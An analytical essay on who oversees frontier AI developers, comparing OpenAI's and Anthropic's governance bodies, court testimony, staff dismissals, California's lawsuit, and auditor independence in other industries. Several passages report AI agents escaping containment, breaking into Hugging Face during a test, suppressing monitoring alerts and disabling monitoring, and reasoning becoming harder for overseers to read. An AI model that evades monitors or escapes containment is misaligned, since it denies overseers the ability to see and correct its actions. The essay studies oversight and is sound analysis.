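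It is less certain who would win a dispute between the founders and the trust. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as letting the founders overrule the trust if Anthropic's employees side with them. If that is right, the trust's independence depends partly on the goodwill of the people it is supposed to oversee. In the pre-listing certificate of incorporation, loops found no way for other shareholders to override the trust without its consent, and inferred that any such mechanism must be in the trust agreement. That agreement was not public at the time, and the trust had no duty to make public filings about it. Anthropic has said that the trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors, so the chief executive does not appoint them, but outsiders can't check what else the agreement allows.

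The board also has a safety and risk committee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* names its members as Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust fills both their seats, so neither owes his position to the founders. But because the trust controls the board, Anthropic is exempt from some of Nasdaq's rules on independent committees. Anthropic is using the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister, on the nominations and governance committee.

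Anthropic rewrote its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026. The policy now relies mainly on roadmaps of planned safeguards and on risk reports, in which the company describes the dangers it sees in its models and argues that its protections are adequate. The policy calls for outside experts to review these reports in some circumstances, but Anthropic chooses the experts. If competitors are close behind, the policy no longer commits Anthropic to pause when its safeguards fall short. Mowshowitz sees the same attitude in the prospectus, which he reads as showing that Anthropic is willing to host outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too.

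### The other three, and a comparison

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have no body like the trust or the Foundation. In the frameworks they had published by the end of 2025, all three kept the decision among their own staff. At Google DeepMind, internal councils would review a safety case (a written argument that a model's risks are acceptable) before a release and before some large internal deployments. Meta left approval to a leadership team and said it would stop developing a model with critical risks that it could not reduce. xAI assigned each risk to a named "owner" inside the company. Ordinary shareholders could not easily have intervened, because Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Meta, Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold most at Google's parent company, and Elon Musk controls xAI.

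| Body | Who chooses and removes its members | Where its information comes from | What it can stop | Must it publish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Safety and Security Committee | The Foundation's board, most of whose members also sit on the company's board | Papers and meetings of the company's board | Releases; perhaps training and internal use, through its right of approval | No, but the company must report on its mission every year |
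| OpenAI: Safety Advisory Group | The company's leadership | Internal tests, and outside experts if OpenAI asks them | Nothing; it makes recommendations | No |
| Anthropic: Long-Term Benefit Trust | The existing trustees | Unclear without the trust agreement | Nothing directly; it can replace a majority of the directors | No |
| Anthropic: board of directors | The trust for a majority; mainly the founders for the rest, once the company lists | Mainly management | Training, internal use or release, through its authority over management | Only what the law requires of a listed company |
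| Google DeepMind: safety councils (2025) | Management | Internal safety cases | Releases and some large internal deployments | No |
| Meta: leadership team (2025) | Management | Internal risk assessments | Development and release | No |
| xAI: risk owners (2025) | Management | Internal tests | Systems already in use | No |

### Appointment, money and information

According to the documents, none of these bodies is clearly separate from management in all three of appointment, money and information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust comes closest, because its trustees choose their own successors and have no financial stake, though much depends on an agreement that outsiders haven't read. But the Trust is also the furthest from decisions about models. OpenAI's committee can stop a release much more directly, and two of its members do not sit on the company's board. But it answers to a board made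 up mostly of company directors, at a charity whose wealth is largely OpenAI stock.

Information is the weakest point for both companies. At OpenAI, the advisory group, the leadership, the company's board and the Foundation's committee can all end up relying on the same internal tests. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team, which was behind those tests and assessed catastrophic risks, but OpenAI replied that the team still exists (Constantin, *OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026). To settle such a question, the committee would need its own people inside the company, because another briefing from the same executives would not be enough. The memorandum already entitles the committee to ask for those people.

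The claim that these companies have one-dimensional governance is too strong for OpenAI and Anthropic when applied to appointments, since Altman cannot simply dismiss Kolter and Anthropic's founders do not elect most of its board. It looks about right when applied to information. The other three companies' 2025 frameworks give little reason to doubt the claim in any respect.

These judgments concern rights as written, and the documents contain almost no information about how often anyone uses them. The public learned from Kolter's sworn testimony, in a lawsuit between Musk and Altman, that OpenAI's committee had formally asked for two delays. OpenAI did not have to publish anything that would have revealed those requests.

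### Outside ratings

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns about the dangers of advanced AI, publishes an AI Safety Index that grades AI companies. For the December 2025 edition, a panel of independent experts used public documents and a voluntary company survey to grade eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas, including governance and accountability. Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ overall, Google DeepMind received a C, and xAI and Meta received grades in the D range.

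Stelling and colleagues examined only the safety frameworks, but in more detail, using 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The frameworks scored between 8% and 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would still have reached only 52%, so the low scores aren't due only to a few weak companies.

Both exercises came before OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, Anthropic's rewritten policy and its prospectus, so the individual scores are out of date. They also can't settle the question of independence, because a company could raise its scores by describing its committees more fully without giving any of them a new source of information. The Future of Life Institute is not a neutral party, since it has called for a halt to the development of superintelligence, although the panel rather than the institute's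 staff set the grades.

### Why the companies want the last word

One reason for the companies to keep final decisions internal is that the decisions are technical and constant. In November, OpenAI described teams of its strongest models constantly trying to break out of its training systems, and reviews at every stage of a model's development. Somebody has to interpret the results quickly, and outsiders usually know less about the models and add to the risk of leaks. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI aims to confirm internally that safeguards are sufficient and then show this to outsiders, which would allow scrutiny without giving anyone else the decision.

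Anthropic's argument is more about motives. The Standard reports that Anthropic's filing describes the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The company's share structure protects them from investors who might want faster launches, and it warns investors that its public purpose may lead it to delay or abandon profitable opportunities. An outside body would not necessarily be more cautious than founders who have worried about AI for years, and might be easier for a government or a competitor to influence.

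Both arguments have some merit, but neither shows that insiders should have the final say. The need for expertise is a good reason to let a company's engineers run the tests and explain the results to whoever decides, and urgency is a good reason to let them stop a model without asking anyone. Neither gives them a special claim to decide when it is safe to restart the model. That decision is usually less urgent, and it comes when commercial pressure is greatest.

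Protection from investors doesn't remove that pressure either. Each of Anthropic's founders holds more than 240 million ordinary shares, according to Financial Express, so the people with the special votes would also gain a great deal from a higher share price. Competition puts pressure on them too. On Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to build better AI. A founder who believed that Anthropic was the safest of the leading companies might see falling behind as a danger to the world, and could justify a risky launch even without a financial motive.

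## What happened when internal checks were tested

In November 2023, OpenAI's board used its strongest power and dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. The nonprofit board then controlled all of OpenAI and answered to no shareholders. The directors gave almost no public explanation, saying that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). Most employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, unless the directors resigned. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had voted against him left the board.

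The public learned much more in the spring of 2026, when several of the people involved in 2023 testified under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now owns a competitor, had sued the company over its shift towards profit.

### What the 2023 board knew

The directors had better information than their short statement suggested. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who played a major role in the removal, testified that he had spent months gathering evidence about Altman. Other witnesses said Altman resisted the board's oversight and accused him of being dishonest with senior colleagues (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI*). Altman mostly answered that he wasn't aware of the accusations, or asked Musk's lawyer to point him to the specific testimony.

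Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, said the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication". If so, the directors had trouble overseeing launches well before they tried to replace the chief executive.

The most useful witness is probably Mira Murati, who was OpenAI's technology chief and briefly ran the company while Altman was out. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reports her testimony that he had at times deceived her and others. She shared the board's main complaint but still wanted him to remain chief executive, and she pressed the directors for a fuller justification because she feared the company would fall apart.

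Murati also described a much smaller episode that bears more directly on safety. She testified that Altman told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal board that reviewed models before release, and that he was not telling the truth. If she is right, the chief executive could have had a model skip a safety review without overruling anyone, by misinforming the person who was supposed to submit it.

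Some of these witnesses had reasons to be hostile. Murati now runs her own AI company, and Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him. Still, the basic sequence of events isn't in dispute. The directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, and they had evidence that didn't come from him. They lost because OpenAI would have been worth very little without its staff, and the staff sided with Altman.

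Madison worried about who appoints and pays a reviewer, and OpenAI's 2023 board was fairly independent in both respects. But it still depended on employees and investors, because they could destroy the company it was trying to govern. A board that had explained itself better might have won some of them over, so the case doesn't prove that directors can never control a popular chief executive. The dispute was also about Altman's candour rather than a particular dangerous model, and employees who would leave over his dismissal might have accepted a three-month delay to a release.

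### The two delays

OpenAI's nonprofit now has a Safety and Security Committee designed for such delays. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified at the same trial on 12 May 2026 that on two occasions "we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said many other releases had also slipped because the committee wanted more information before its final review. Not For Private Gain, which found the passage in the trial transcript, adds that Kolter reported no pushback when the committee used its authority.

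This is the best public evidence that an internal check at a frontier developer has worked. The committee used its power more than once, and the company complied. Kolter was under oath, which makes his account more reliable than a company blog post, although he was describing his own committee's work.

It is hard to know how much resistance the committee would have overcome if it had met any. Kolter's public account leaves out which models were delayed, for how long, and what worried the committee. Management may have accepted the delays because it respected the committee, or because they were short and cost little. Getting another week of testing for a minor product is much easier than holding back the company's flagship while a competitor is launching.

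The informal delays may matter more than the formal ones. If a launch can't go ahead until the committee is satisfied, executives have a strong reason to answer its questions, though the committee still has to know which questions to ask.

Asked at the trial whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research, Bret Taylor, the chair of both OpenAI boards, indicated that it didn't. He called it a "grantmaking organization" and said that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". Not For Private Gain takes this as a sign that OpenAI's leaders don't see the nonprofit as the overseer that the attorneys general had in mind. That may be reading too much into his answer, since an overseer doesn't need its own research staff.

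The committee's known successes also all concern releases, but OpenAI's worst failure of 2026 happened before any release, when agents in a test broke into Hugging Face. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". A committee of part-time directors could question launches well and still never hear about such a decision. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the company had told the committee about earlier failures to contain its agents. OpenAI has since said the committee will oversee its investigation of the incident.

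### Pauses and a weaker promise

OpenAI's management itself ordered the August pause in training, even though it set the company back in a race with competitors. This is evidence against the view that safety frameworks are only for show, but the pause came after the harm. Not For Private Gain also objects that OpenAI worked out isolated test environments, tighter network access and extra monitoring only when it already needed them, and that it restarted its largest run without adding safeguards for a critical model to its Preparedness Framework.

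The safeguards might have been good, but a company that writes its restart conditions during a pause knows how much each extra week costs and may be tempted to choose conditions it can meet soon. If OpenAI had written its conditions a year earlier, outsiders could at least have compared the promise with the result.

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training at other times in the summer and autumn of 2026, and OpenAI also shelved a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Shelving a model is a stronger sign of caution than a short pause, because it gives up revenue that a pause only delays. These decisions make it hard to argue that the companies will always choose speed. They are weaker evidence about internal checks, because a management free to stop work is also free to resume it. Testing whether anyone else could have prolonged a pause would require a case where management wanted to restart and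 somebody refused.

A promise to pause might bind a company's future managers, but only if they can't easily change it. Anthropic weakened its promise in February 2026 by making it depend on how close its competitors are. A serious argument for this change is that if the most careful company stops alone, less careful ones will reach the same capabilities anyway, and the world may be no safer.

A company with a large lead can easily keep a promise to pause. When rivals are close, it loses more by pausing and is most tempted to explain away a bad test result, so Anthropic removed the commitment where it was most needed. Someone who thinks the new policy is more honest, or even wiser, can still count this as a check that gave way to competition. Anthropic's later pauses show that it may stop without having promised to, but outsiders now have less to hold it to if it doesn't.

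### Employees as a check

A safety researcher may see a worrying result months before a director does, and can raise it with colleagues, managers or outside experts. Employees are therefore an important source of information for every other check. But the company can fire them, and OpenAI has a history of disputes over what its employees may tell outsiders.

In 2024 OpenAI dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for alleged leaking. Woo and Palazzolo's *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* reported that Aschenbrenner had worked on a safety team and was an ally of Sutskever, and that it wasn't clear what either man had leaked. The same year, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind wrote an open letter saying that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns about risk.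 Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained that they gave few details about those concerns, though that is roughly what one would expect from people who say they aren't allowed to speak.

A more serious dispute began around the start of October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Wang helped lead the company's work on safety cases. Balesni tested whether models behave as intended and was working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable.

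That last subject had become contentious inside OpenAI. Many AI agents write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act, and overseers read it for signs of trouble. According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem*, OpenAI had recently changed its models' design so that they could think for longer before producing each piece of this text. The change seems to make the models more capable, but it may also leave overseers less reasoning to read. Korbak said he had been warning for months that the company was losing its ability to monitor what its agents think, and he believes it dismissed him for these warnings.

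OpenAI gave a different reason. In a statement on 1 October, which Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026) quotes, it said that an investigation had found that the three "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The researchers say that the company gave each of them a separate explanation:

| Researcher | The reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's reply |
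|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and nobody told him what he had said wrong |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
| Wang | She accessed an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it |

Korbak, Wang and Balesni set out their case in an open letter on 8 October to the Safety and Security Committee, the internal Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they deny leaking the story of the new model design to the press and say the article damaged their own efforts to get companies to agree on limits. By their account, Balesni had discussed his outside work with directors and senior executives, and had removed sensitive details from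 documents before sharing them. Wang says she opened one sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes.

OpenAI replied the next day. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes a note from the company's research leaders, who said the investigation had uncovered a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter". They said the dismissals "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out", and that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for that. They didn't describe the breach, saying the company generally keeps employment matters private.

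We can't tell from this who is right. Three prominent internal critics lost their jobs together, and Korbak says he got nothing in writing, according to Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). That looks bad for OpenAI. But a company has a legitimate interest in controlling details of its unreleased models, and if the three had broken different rules, one would expect three different explanations. OpenAI had also tolerated a good deal of criticism before the firings. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi (Zvi Mowshowitz's blogging name), quotes an earlier post in which Korbak said he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy that he was allowed to say so.

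Each side also has an incentive to give the account it gave. Understanding AI points out that a company that had retaliated against its critics would have strong reasons not to admit it, as would employees who had leaked secrets.

The remaining employees don't know what the breach was, so they can't easily tell which conversations with outside evaluators are safe. Cautious employees will therefore say less, which weakens oversight even if OpenAI's account is entirely true. The three asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. Doing so would take little effort and would help regardless of which side is right.

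The dismissals also expose a weakness in the committee that received the letter, because the committee relies on tests by people whom management can dismiss. Caputo's proposal to protect safety staff from removal was meant to address this. Under such a rule, someone outside management would have had to examine the evidence against the three before they were dismissed. That would have protected them from dismissal on a pretext, and it would also have protected OpenAI's reputation if the charge was genuine.

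Existing law offers narrower protection. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars frontier developers from retaliating against employees who manage the most serious risks for reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or a violation of SB 53. These employees can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or suitable people inside the company, but the law doesn't list outside evaluators such as METR. Korbak's internal warnings might qualify, but he would have to connect them to his dismissal, and an ordinary disagreement about model design may not count as a report of catastrophic danger.

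Korbak worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. So far it has not, and in November it signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. According to thezvi, the three researchers objected that the terms fell well short of what Altman had promised.

An employee can also resign and criticize the company publicly. David Robinson, a senior member of OpenAI's safety systems team, left in late September and wrote in *The Atlantic* that the company's "unimpeded optimism" had made things dangerous. Resigning gives critics more freedom to publish but ends their access to new information about the company.

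### California goes to court

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. His office had announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The suit also names the OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company and was meant to oversee it.

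In the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about how closely it watched them. He says OpenAI puts safeguards on the models it releases but deliberately leaves them off or removes them during training and experiments. He also claims that in the weeks before the attack the company "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped, and that it broke its own internal policies. He blames a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

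The allegation about internal policies matters most here. If the state can prove it, the case will document a company departing from its written rules before anything had gone publicly wrong, which outsiders can almost never see. The other claims could be true even if OpenAI followed its rules, because the rules could have been too weak.

Bonta also alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. This figure is from the state's description of what OpenAI told it, and it might count incidents of very different severity equally, such as an agent briefly reaching a forbidden website and an agent breaking into another company. The state says OpenAI refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knows of.

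According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, its blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If this is accurate, even a law-enforcement agency with the power to demand documents had learned little after months. The same office had negotiated OpenAI's restructuring a year earlier and has a right to regular meetings with its leaders. It would be unwise to assume that a committee of part-time directors would get more cooperation, although it may, because the company has less to fear from it than from a prosecutor.

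In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports that OpenAI had published since the attack and the safeguards it had strengthened, and said the company would continue to engage constructively with the attorney general.

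He has a point about being singled out, because models made by Anthropic and Meta have also got into other organisations' systems without permission. Not For Private Gain, however, considers OpenAI's incident arguably the most serious. Bonta cites OpenAI's disclosures against it, including a report in October that agents in internal use were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If disclosures mainly supply evidence for lawsuits, companies will publish less, unless the law also penalises them for withholding information.

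California wants a judge to order changes to how OpenAI tests and monitors its models, and to make it give up profits from the practices at issue. It also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). Those penalties would be trivial for OpenAI unless the court counts a very large number of violations. An order to change its testing could matter much more because OpenAI's executives could not lift it themselves, though it would still come long after the attack.

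### How far the cases can be trusted

| Case | Who acted | Did management resist? | Before or after harm? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's removal, 2023 | The nonprofit board | Yes | No specific harm at issue | The board lost within days |
| Two requests for delay | The Safety and Security Committee | No, according to Kolter | Apparently before | OpenAI delayed the models |
| Anthropic's promise to pause | The company, by rewriting it | – | Before | A weaker promise |
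| OpenAI's August pause | Management | – | After | Training resumed within weeks |
| Warnings about unreadable reasoning | Safety researchers | Disputed | Before | OpenAI dismissed them, for other reasons by its account |
| California's lawsuit | The attorney general | Yes | After | Undecided |

The two delays show that internal checks at these companies have sometimes had an effect. But in none of these cases did a reviewer inside a company oppose a determined management and win. The 2023 board tried and lost, and Kolter's committee doesn't seem to have met resistance from management.

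The board's defeat in 2023 is weak evidence about what would happen next time, because it is only one case. OpenAI has a different structure now, and the attorneys general would probably take an interest if its leaders tried to ignore the committee. The 2023 board also made its task harder by explaining so little. Still, there is no example of the new arrangements holding, and the employees and investors who decided the outcome in 2023 now have far more money at stake.

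Commercial pressure is clearest in the 2023 reversal and in Anthropic's policy. It is less clear in the October dismissals, where the researchers allege it and OpenAI denies it. The August pause could support either side, since OpenAI gave up time to competitors but decided for itself when to end the pause.

Almost all of this evidence concerns OpenAI, largely because of the repeated lawsuits against it. Without Musk's lawsuit, an outsider could reasonably have concluded that Kolter's committee had never delayed anything. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI may have had similar disputes that nobody has had to describe under oath. A company with few known disputes might have excellent checks, or it might have none that anyone uses.

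The missing cases could make internal checks look more or less effective. Managers may have dropped risky plans because they expected a committee to refuse, in which case the check worked but left no record. Committees may also have approved models they should have stopped, and if no harm followed, nobody would have had a reason to investigate. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose when and how the committee has used its powers, and what the company told the committee about the incidents leading up to July. The disclosure would appear in the first annual report that OpenAI owes the public under its restructuring agreements.

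## What studies of auditors in other industries found

It's hard to tell from OpenAI's disputes what difference an independent reviewer would have made, because nobody can rerun them with one. But in a few cases, researchers studying other industries could compare two opinions of the same factory, bank or bond, where one reviewer had less reason to please the client.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

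The best evidence comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. In 1996 its High Court ordered plants that might pollute heavily to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant studied hired and paid a private firm to do the audit. The firm's staff visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollution and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator.

The court had worried about conflicts of interest, and its rules look strict on paper. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, and couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator could strike off anyone who filed a false report. But *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper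 audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000 to carry out. So many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

With the regulator's help, the researchers ran a randomised trial on 473 plants over two years. About half the plants kept the old system. The others got four changes:

- The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
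- Engineers from independent colleges remeasured a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. Auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

Near the end of the trial, engineers also made surprise visits to some plants under the old system and found that the ordinary audits were unreliable. About 29% of the auditors' readings falsely put pollution within the legal limit. For particulates, the soot and dust from boiler chimneys, auditors reported that 7% of plants were over the limit, while the engineers found that 59% were. Most of the auditors' particulate readings fell just below the limit, as one would expect if they were inventing numbers to pass plants without attracting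 attention.

Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. Auditing firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants with the new rules, so the improvement didn't come just from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones. The improvement was incomplete, since a suspicious number of particulate readings still fell just below the limit.

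Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for some of the difference, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the highest readings. Water pollution fell, but air pollution didn't change detectably.

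Nearly all the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly rose. Honest reports seem to have changed behaviour mainly where a plant had reason to fear punishment. The regulator threatened closure or cut off power more than 70% of the time when a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but less than 10% of the time when a plant was only slightly over.

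Because the four changes were introduced together, the trial can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes reinforce one another. A reputation for leniency helps an auditor win business if plants can still choose their auditors, and an auditor can take a higher fee and keep making up numbers if nobody rechecks the readings. There is some weaker evidence about individual changes. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, just as the accuracy bonus began, and auditors who had recently faced a back-check became more accurate at plants outside the scheme too. The researchers didn't randomise either of these, so other explanations are possible.

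The researchers estimate very roughly that the new system cost $1,300 per plant and produced $7,300 in benefits. They also warn that the effect might fade over a longer period, for example if the engineers doing the back-checks began to collude with the auditors.

### One bank, two supervisors

State and federal supervisors take turns examining many of the smaller banks in the United States, usually every 12 or 18 months. The rotation is fixed, so a bank in trouble can't choose the more lenient examiner. This creates a natural experiment, in which researchers compare treatments they didn't assign. Both supervisors apply the same rules and score the bank from 1 (best) to 5.

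*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) compared the scores that state and federal examiners gave the same banks between 1996 and 2010. Federal examiners were almost twice as likely to downgrade a bank, and state examiners often raised the score again at the next visit. The gap was widest for the quality of a bank's management, probably the part of the score where examiners have the most discretion.

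The evidence suggests that the state examiners were too lenient, rather than that the federal examiners were too harsh. States whose examiners were more lenient than their federal counterparts had more bank failures, and the tougher examinations didn't seem to reduce lending. Banks that had received worse scores from federal than from state examiners were also more likely to become "problem banks" later. This last result is partly circular, because a problem bank is one that examiners have scored 4 or 5. Lenient supervisors also weren't assigned to states at random, so other differences between states might explain the failures. In 2013 the researchers wrote that the inconsistency made regulation less effective, but in the version published in 2014, also called *Inconsistent Regulators*, they wrote only that it "may" do so.

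Fees could explain some of the leniency. State supervisors fund their work by charging banks in proportion to their assets, whereas the federal supervisors in the study charge nothing for these examinations. State supervisors were especially lenient towards larger banks, which pay more. However, a supervisor might also go easy on a large bank because many local people depend on it.

The local economy seems to have mattered more than anything else the researchers tested. When a state's unemployment rate rose by one standard deviation, the gap between state and federal scores widened by around 50%. State supervisors apparently worried about local jobs and credit, and became more lenient just when banks were under the most strain. A government agency that reviewed AI companies but took no money from them could still have a similar problem if the politicians overseeing it wanted those companies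 to beat foreign rivals.

Expertise made some difference too. State examiners were closer to federal ones in states that spent more of their budget on training or had more experienced staff. The number of examiners per bank had no detectable effect.

Agarwal and colleagues also found some evidence that banks prepared for visits from the tougher federal examiners, with reported profits, expenses and bad loans beginning to change in the six months before the examiners arrived. An AI developer that knows when its reviewers are coming could similarly tighten its monitoring for a few weeks and relax it afterwards.

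Before the rotation, both supervisors had examined many of these banks every year. After the supervisors began alternating, the banks' scores improved and they reported fewer bad loans than similar banks whose supervision hadn't changed. The researchers take this as a sign that supervision had become laxer. Rotation reduced the banks' paperwork somewhat, but it also meant that the stricter supervisor regularly stopped examining each bank for a time.

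Some companies go further and change their regulator. Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision in 2007, after its previous regulators became more critical of its property appraisals and some of its riskier loans. The same office supervised Washington Mutual, whose collapse in 2008 was the largest bank failure in US history. Congressional investigators blamed that failure largely on slow corrective action, which they traced to inconsistent oversight by the office and a second federal regulator.

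### Who pays for a bond rating

Rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. In the early 1970s, Moody's charged the companies that issued the bonds, while Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged the investors who used its ratings. In July 1974, S&P began charging issuers too.

*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P began charging issuers. When only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. Once S&P also charged them, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. They rose only for bonds where S&P had more to gain from a generous rating, such as those likely to bring in higher fees, or where the issuer had more to gain from a better one.

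The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a whole category. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this modest bias saved the issuer of a typical bond $51,000 a year in interest, in 1974 dollars, which gave issuers a good reason to care about the rating.

Other things were changing in the bond market around the same time. According to Financial History (2015), the US Securities and Exchange Commission tied securities dealers' capital requirements to bond ratings in 1975, which made high ratings more useful. That change should have affected both agencies, so comparing S&P with Moody's removes most of its effect. A more serious limitation is that higher ratings aren't necessarily less accurate. S&P might have been too strict before 1974, although that wouldn't easily explain why its ratings rose only where the conflict of interest was greatest.

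Money can influence a reviewer through its owners' other investments as well as through fees. In *Does it matter who owns Moody's?*, Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2015) studied the period from 2001 to 2010, when Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors together owned about 23.5% of Moody's. They found that Moody's gave more favourable ratings than S&P did to companies in which these two investors had important holdings. An AI evaluator's funders could create the same problem by owning shares in a developer.

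The effect was much smaller for bond ratings than for the Gujarat audits. One possible reason is that a rating agency needs the trust of investors, who can eventually see which borrowers default. In Gujarat, hardly anyone was checking the auditors' work, and many of their clients wanted a passing report at a low price.

### Boeing checks its own aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft manufacturers' employees do much of the work of certifying a new design. At Boeing, these employees were supposed to act on the FAA's behalf while Boeing paid and managed them. The FAA delegates this work partly because it doesn't have enough engineers to check everything itself, and partly because the people who understand an aircraft best usually work for the company that designed it.

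The FAA delegated much of the safety review of MCAS, software on the 737 MAX that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings triggered it on two flights, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

Delegation was only part of the problem. In a 2021 settlement with US prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. As a result, pilots' manuals and training materials didn't mention MCAS. A jury acquitted one of the two pilots in 2022. The deception concerned a decision about pilot training that the FAA made itself, so ending delegation wouldn't have prevented it.

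The case has no comparison group. Companies have certified many safe aircraft under the same arrangement, and FAA engineers might have missed the flaw too. Even so, Congress considered the danger serious enough to change the law in 2020. It gave the FAA a direct say over which company employees could do this work and prohibited their employers from interfering.

### Examiners who work inside the bank

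Supervisors assign a team of examiners to each of the largest US banks all year, and many of these examiners have desks in the bank's offices. These resident examiners read internal risk reports, question managers, follow up on earlier problems and decide what needs a closer look. They are the nearest equivalent in banking to embedded evaluators, who are outside reviewers working inside an AI developer with access to its internal systems.

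An examiner who is at a bank every week can notice when a risk committee stops meeting or a trading desk suddenly grows. But this closeness can lead to capture, in which examiners come to see things as the bank's staff do. Examiners need the staff to answer their questions, so they may start to avoid awkward ones. They may also come to like the people they work with, or hope for a job at the bank.

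In 2009 David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, reviewed bank supervision at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and reported that its staff were too deferential to the banks. In 2012 the New York Fed fired Carmen Segarra, an examiner assigned to Goldman Sachs. She said she was fired for refusing to soften a criticism of Goldman's policy on conflicts of interest. The New York Fed denied this, and a federal court dismissed her lawsuit. These accounts make regulatory capture plausible, but they can't show how common it is.

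Agarwal and colleagues looked for capture in the state and federal scores and didn't find it. Lenient states were no more corrupt than others by the usual measures, and their examiners were less likely to move to jobs in private finance. If examiners had been going easy on banks in the hope of being hired, one would expect them to be more likely to make that move. The researchers think the lenient states had weaker examiners, whom banks were less keen to hire.

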